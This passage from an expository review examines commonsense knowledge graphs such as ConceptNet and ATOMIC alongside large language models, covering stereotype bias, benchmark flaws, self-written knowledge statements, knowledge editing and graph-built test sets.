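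A graph extracted from GPT-4o can't include customs that GPT-4o never learned, so it can pass knowledge to smaller models but is unlikely to fill the largest gaps. Tonga and colleagues chose countries they expected the model to know well. Their graph treats each country as a single culture, although Indonesian customs vary enough between provinces that the test questions cover eleven of them. They also warn that the graph may repeat stereotypes, a problem they didn't study in depth.

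### Stereotypes and unequal coverage

Older graphs that people helped write contain stereotypes too. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues searched ConceptNet for 329 words that describe people by origin, religion, gender or profession. They found roughly 100,000 triples, including (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing). They also searched GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites and other text.

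One program classified the sentiment of each statement, and another classified its regard, meaning the level of respect it showed for the group. In ConceptNet, on average, 4.5% of the statements about a group were positive or negative in sentiment, and 3.4% were positive or negative in regard. The figures for GenericsKB were 36.5% and 38.6%. These figures include favourable generalisations, such as the claim that British people are brilliant, because Mehrabi and colleagues count those as harmful too.

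The classifiers make many mistakes, so the totals are rough. When people labelled a sample of ConceptNet's triples, the sentiment classifier had flagged 26% of those they considered prejudiced. The regard classifier had flagged 70%, but the same people considered about two-thirds of the triples it flagged as prejudiced to be free of prejudice.

The groups also differ greatly in how many facts ConceptNet has about them. The average is about 300 triples per word, with a standard deviation of about 376, and some words have thousands while others have none. A program will find far less to reason with in a story about people from a neglected group, so this is a problem of coverage as well as fairness. When a group has few triples, each one has more influence. If one of only five triples about a nationality is an insult, a system that retrieves all five will always include the insult.

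Models trained on the graph can learn the prejudices in it. COMET, trained on ConceptNet, generated (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty). Some of this bias may have come from the ordinary text used to train COMET's underlying language model. Mehrabi and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by removing every ConceptNet triple that either classifier had marked as positive or negative, then retraining COMET.

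| | COMET | COMET, filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Quality, according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |

The share of neutral triples rose by about five points, but quality, which people judged by validity, fell by about six. The filter removed triples for their tone, true or not, so it could delete "nurses help people" along with "lawyers are dishonest". The regard program's many false alarms must have removed other sound triples. People, such as the workers who checked some of ATOMIC 2020's imports from ConceptNet, can tell an insult from an unpleasant fact more reliably than these classifiers can. But checking by hand costs more, and the results depend on the workers' prejudices.

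## What a graph adds to a large language model

The gaps in ConceptNet and ATOMIC matter less if a program can get the missing facts from a large language model. These models now do well on the older commonsense tests without a graph, so a graph is worth adding only if it supplies something the models lack.

### Scores without a graph

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collects the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for their models on 52 tests. Models had reached 80% on all but two of the tests from before 2023, and both exceptions use video. The three companies adopted no new commonsense tests after 2023, and they tend to drop a test once their models do well on it. That is probably why the leading models of 2026 seem to have no published CommonsenseQA scores.

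Models can still fail newer tests. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of 100 brainteasers that people find very easy, in 20 categories that each target a known weakness. The best of eight leading models scored 80.3% in early 2026, and accuracy in the hardest categories averaged 40%. Models released since then may well do better. The researchers attribute the failures to rules of thumb that usually work, not to missing knowledge. If they are right, a graph would help little with these questions, because extra facts don't help a model recognize when to abandon a rule of thumb.

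### How much of the error lies in the questions

Some of the remaining errors are reasonable answers that the official key marks wrong. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) examined 125 questions each from CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. Five people rated each answer's plausibility without seeing the alternatives. On both tests, the answer with the highest average rating differed from the official one in 22.4% of questions. In one of them, Ash makes up for a failed test by retaking it, and the question is how Ash will feel. Raters gave "proud" 4.8 out of 5, but the official answer is one of the other two, "relieved" or "accomplished".

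Palta and colleagues read these doubtful questions and found a problem with nearly all of them, usually ambiguity or an answer that didn't fit the question. They then compared GPT-4 with people who saw all the options.

| | CommonsenseQA, sound | CommonsenseQA, doubtful | SocialIQA, sound | SocialIQA, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 59.3% | 89.9% | 53.8% |
| People | 92.6% | 70.4% | 94.4% | 71.2% |

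The percentages imply that GPT-4 missed 18 of 115 CommonsenseQA questions, including 11 of the 27 doubtful ones. If it had missed doubtful questions only as often as sound ones, it would have made about nine errors in total. Roughly half of its errors therefore came from whatever made those questions doubtful, and the same calculation for SocialIQA gives a little under half. This early 2024 version of GPT-4 already matched people on the sound CommonsenseQA questions. A stronger model makes fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions should account for a larger share of its errors.

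A test of a related skill, choosing the right sense of a word in a sentence, supports the same conclusion for 2026 models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that rescoring the same answers after the last round of corrections to the answer key raised the scores of large language models by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but those of systems trained specially for the task by less than one point.

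Scores also depend on how researchers present the questions. Some older studies had models score each SocialIQA answer separately, and strong models did about 30% worse than people. According to *In Case You Missed It* (2024), most of that gap disappears when the model is given all the options together, as people are. Memorised questions seem to be a smaller problem for CommonsenseQA. *BenchMarker* (2026) flagged only 6% of CommonsenseQA questions as contaminated, meaning that they may have appeared in models' training data, and models did no better on those questions than on the rest.

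Cleaning up a test may not make it much more informative. HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, has ungrammatical options, and models often choose the same answer even when researchers replace the scene with irrelevant text (summarised in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, 2026). A cleaned version keeps about 1,500 of its 10,000 questions. But when Gevers and Daelemans gave four commonsense tests and their revised versions to 23 openly available models (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, 2026), only one revision changed the models' ranking much. They also checked whether the scores helped predict performance on eight other tasks that need unstated knowledge, after allowing for a model's size and general ability. The scores did so consistently for only a few tasks, such as working out what someone falsely believes. The models were fairly small and none was newer than 2024,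 but the result is a reason not to treat a high score as proof that a model will apply common sense elsewhere.

### Three ways to supply knowledge

Suppose someone asks a kitchen assistant to warm soup in a metal bowl. A program can supply the relevant fact in three ways.

- **Triples in the prompt:** the program looks up "metal bowl" in a graph, finds that metal can spark in a microwave, and puts this in front of the request as a sentence. The model itself doesn't change.
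- **Fine-tuning:** developers train the model further on many such triples, often rewritten as questions. The model no longer needs the graph when it answers.
- **Self-written statements:** the model first writes down whatever general knowledge seems relevant, then answers with that text in front of it. This method uses no graph.

Triples in the prompt have helped most when they contained the answer, as in Canedo's questions about Wikidata. ConceptNet's paths added only three points on the cooking videos. Fine-tuning has mainly helped small models. The obvious alternative to a graph is to have the model write its own statements, because it can fit them to the situation and isn't limited to what someone has stored.

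### Statements that a model writes for itself

*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes ChatGPT as good at answering commonsense questions but poor at identifying the knowledge needed to answer them. *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) tested two later models, Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies a second sentence as following from a premise, contradicting it or doing neither (neutral). In one pair, the premise describes a woman with a very big grin, and the second sentence says she has been shot. The wording doesn't rule this out, but a person who had been shot would normally look hurt. The researchers used 2,000 pairs from SNLI, which draws on short image captions, and 2,000 from ANLI, which pairs longer passages with sentences people wrote to fool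 models.

For each pair, the model wrote one commonsense statement. It classified the pair in two other sessions, once with the statement in its prompt and once without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated each statement from 1 to 10. In a final condition, the program used the answer given with the statement if the rating was high enough, and the other answer if it wasn't. The cutoff was 9, or 8 for Llama on ANLI. Jayaweera and colleagues chose these cutoffs on 500 pairs and applied them to the remaining 1,500. They had the model write new statements five times and averaged the results.

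| Model and test | Statements rated 9 or 10 | Accuracy, no statements | Accuracy, all statements | Accuracy, selected statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SNLI | 44.0% | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| Llama, ANLI | 37.5% | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss, SNLI | 64.0% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss, ANLI | 57.2% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Using every statement raised accuracy in two cases and lowered it in two, for a slightly negative average change. Using only selected statements raised accuracy in every case, by 3.9 to 8.5 points. However, the judge was given the correct label when it rated the statements, so it could give a low rating to any statement that pointed to the wrong answer. A working system would not have that label. This kind of selection can raise a score even if the statements contribute nothing. Suppose two programs guess independently and are each right 65% of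 the time. Someone who knows the answers and picks the correct guess whenever there is one will be right 88% of the time. Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are normally unavailable and leave open how to choose statements without them.

The ratings also don't measure truth, although the paper calls them factuality. The judge was told to rate how *helpful* a statement was, so a true but irrelevant one would score badly. Llama's 44% therefore can't be compared with the 91% of ATOMIC 2020 triples that raters accepted as true or likely.

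The statements mostly made the models less likely to answer "neutral". On SNLI, gpt-oss recognised 69% of contradictions with statements and 48% without them, but its accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 96% to 74%. A statement that someone above a metro entrance is probably near a station led to a correct answer. Another, that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, led to the incorrect inference that a woman helping a girl must be her mother. Some of the change may come from the prompts, since only the prompt without a statement asked for a short explanation.

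Even a true statement can lead a model to disregard the text. One passage defined immediate family as parents, guardians, grandparents or a spouse. The model wrote that siblings usually count as immediate family, then failed to notice that the passage left them out. A triple retrieved from a graph could cause the same mistake.

### Naming ConceptNet's relations

When Gawin and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini only examples of ConceptNet's relations, it did badly at identifying them. In a second experiment, they gave it the relations' names and definitions and asked for a ranked list, using 100 pairs of nodes for each relation. The score for a pair was

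score = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

where rank is the position of the stored relation in the list. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. The average score hardly changed whether the model listed three relations, five or ten, but it fell sharply when the model could give only one.

When the model found the stored relation, it usually ranked that relation in the top three, though often not first. This looks more like difficulty with ConceptNet's overlapping labels than a lack of factual knowledge. The test is useful to anyone who wants a model to extend ConceptNet in ConceptNet's format, but it is weak evidence that access to ConceptNet would help the model. It also covers only one small model from 2024.

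### Facts about named people and places

A graph should help more when a question combines common sense with facts about particular people or places. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 such questions. One is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. Acceptable answers are that An isn't a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi didn't come to power through a public election. Wikidata contains the dates and nationalities, but a program also needs the rule that people can't vote before they are born.

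The researchers started with general rules from earlier test sets and used GPT-5.1 to generate more. Two people checked the rules and kept those both considered valid. A program then filled in the rules with people, places and events from Wikidata, and two annotators looked for further causes in each case. The next table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o matched to at least one listed cause. The "obscure" half of the questions involves entities with fewer Wikidata triples.

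| System | Obscure half | Well-known half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1, claims corrected against Wikidata | 56.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1, question turned into a Wikidata query | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% |

Correcting GPT-5.1's claims against Wikidata raised its score by about two points on the well-known half and lowered it by about one on the obscure half, where correction should have helped most. Turning the question into a formal query did far worse, because Wikidata has no entry for why An couldn't vote.

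The table suggests a reason for the small effect. Both halves use the same rules, so if missing facts caused most of the errors, scores should be much lower for obscure entities. They fell by less than five points for every model. Most of the errors must have another cause, such as choosing the wrong explanation, which looking up dates doesn't correct. Some may not be errors, because the lists include only additional causes that both annotators found, and a model could lose credit for a good answer that one of them missed.

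### Whether models still need the graphs

Toroghi and colleagues built their test in a way that supports the view that large models have absorbed what commonsense graphs contain. They used GPT-5.1 to write the general rules, citing its near-perfect results on earlier tests of everyday concepts, but took the facts about named entities from Wikidata because models make up such facts. Twenty years earlier, they would have needed a project like Open Mind Common Sense to collect the rules.

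Yejin Choi, who led the group behind ATOMIC, had already given the graph a limited role. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) calls it a textbook from which neural models learn, and considers even 1.3 million facts far too few to cover everyday life. ATOMIC has no entry for a man who stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, but COMET, a model trained on ATOMIC, inferred that he wanted to start a fire and had probably needed to get a lighter. On this view, a model that has learned enough no longer needs the graph. Choi also describes how GPT-3 had begun to generate a better one.

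*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), based on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, argues for explicit knowledge in a public store. People could examine and verify each item, which would have a source and a context. Chaudhri and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee when a language model will use what it has learned, which matters for robots and for checking facts. Some of their examples are out of date, such as the claim that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic. They describe ConceptNet's triples as awkward or not expressive enough for general knowledge and would prefer richer formal languages, so their proposal is closer to an open version of Cyc than to a larger ConceptNet.

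### Inspecting, correcting and tracing a fact

Anyone can read a triple and judge whether it is sensible, and if the graph is small enough, builders can check it before a system goes into use. This is an advantage over a model's self-written statements, which are just as readable but appear only when someone asks a question. But checking the triples doesn't show how the system reaches its answers. Some systems kept most of their accuracy when researchers corrupted their graphs, so a sensible triple in the input may have had nothing to do with the output. The same doubt applies to statements the model wrote itself.

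Correction is easier to test, because researchers have tried to correct models directly. Knowledge editing changes some of a model's weights to replace a single fact without retraining the model. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) applied this to the habits of particular households. They took objects and three relations from ATOMIC 2020 and used GPT-4o-mini to generate an unusual place for each object and a fact to match. For example, a butter knife in a garage toolbox is for tightening screws. They made 50 such edits in sequence to a three-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on five-choice questions.

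| What the question tests | Example | Score with AlphaEdit, the best method |
|---|---|---|
| The new fact | What do I use my butter knife for? | 93% |
| The same fact, asked differently | What can I use to tighten a screw? | 91% |
| Something that should not change | What is a chef's knife used for? | 87% |
| A conclusion from the new fact | I lost my butter knife, what can I use instead? | 90% |

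These are good results for a small model, but 13% of the answers that should have stayed the same were wrong. Editing may not have caused all of these errors. There is no proper baseline, because Reddy and Kuo list the unedited model's score on this measure as zero, which makes no sense. The model also became less sure of each new fact as the number of edits rose to 200. Reddy and Kuo are inconsistent about whether AlphaEdit withstands this better or worse than its rivals.

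The owner of a graph can change any number of entries without affecting the others. Changing the butter knife's entry, for example, leaves the chef's knife's entry as it was. This advantage is greatest for facts about one household, which no general model could have learned. It doesn't require a graph of everyday facts, however, because a short list of the household's peculiarities in the prompt would also be easy to correct, though the model has to receive the list every time.

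Tracing a fact to its source is less useful for common sense than for encyclopaedic knowledge. If a user doubts that a tired person wants to rest, it hardly helps to learn that an anonymous crowd worker wrote the claim. Recording who wrote each entry is mainly useful for finding other entries by a careless contributor. But a user can't judge a date of birth without a source. In the CommonWhy experiment, even answers counted as correct often included claims that neither Wikidata nor Wikipedia supported, and this problem was worse for obscure entities.

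### Small models

Small models can run on a phone or household device, which saves energy and keeps data at home, but they have less knowledge of their own. *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (2026) compares several small models trained on questions drawn from knowledge graphs. GPT-2's average score on five commonsense tests rose from 52.9% to 57.5% after training on questions from AbstractATOMIC. Another small model, trained on questions from ATOMIC, ConceptNet, Wikidata and WordNet, averaged 68.2%, above GPT-3.5 (65.4%) but below ChatGPT (72.9%).

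The comparison's figure of 65.0% for GPT-4, which is below ChatGPT's, isn't a credible measure of GPT-4's commonsense knowledge, because it includes a score of 43% on CommonsenseQA, while Palta and colleagues measured 84% on their sample. More importantly, Ma and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gain from practice questions comes from learning to choose between answers. Today's small models already follow instructions well, so they have less to gain from such practice. None of these comparisons shows how much these models would still gain from the facts themselves.

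Small models may have more trouble than large ones writing their own commonsense statements instead of taking them from a graph. Llama, the weaker of the two models in *Commonsense on Demand*, produced far fewer helpful statements, and using all its statements lowered its accuracy on SNLI. Even Llama, with 70 billion parameters, is much larger than any model that would run on a phone. A stored graph could supply these statements with little computation, but so could a collection that a large model wrote in advance, such as West and colleagues' ATOMIC-10X.

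### Graphs as raw material

Researchers now often use the graphs to produce tests and training data rather than to answer questions. CaseEdit, for example, uses ATOMIC 2020's objects and relations to build 900 edits and 3,600 questions. *mCSQA* applies CommonsenseQA's method to ConceptNet in eight languages, but uses GPT-3.5 instead of crowd workers to write the questions and the extra wrong answers. Each question cost about 0.2 cents, compared with 33 cents for CommonsenseQA.

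ConceptNet is useful for writing test questions because it has entries in many languages, so the questions don't have to be translated. A translated test would miss knowledge that depends on distinctions between words in one language. An English question about how we make a cake has the options roast, broil, grill, toast and bake, which all become the same word in Japanese. A Japanese question about which word for "I" an elderly person would use has options that all become "me" in English.

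The low cost comes partly from having people check fewer questions. GPT-3.5 tried to answer every question, and two people checked only the ones it got wrong. If both agreed with the official answer, the question went into the "hard" group. Questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly went into the "easy" group without human review, and they make up 1,071 of the 1,363 English test questions. A bad question could remain in the easy group if GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when writing it and when answering it. A graph can help vary a test's subjects, but people still have to check the answers.
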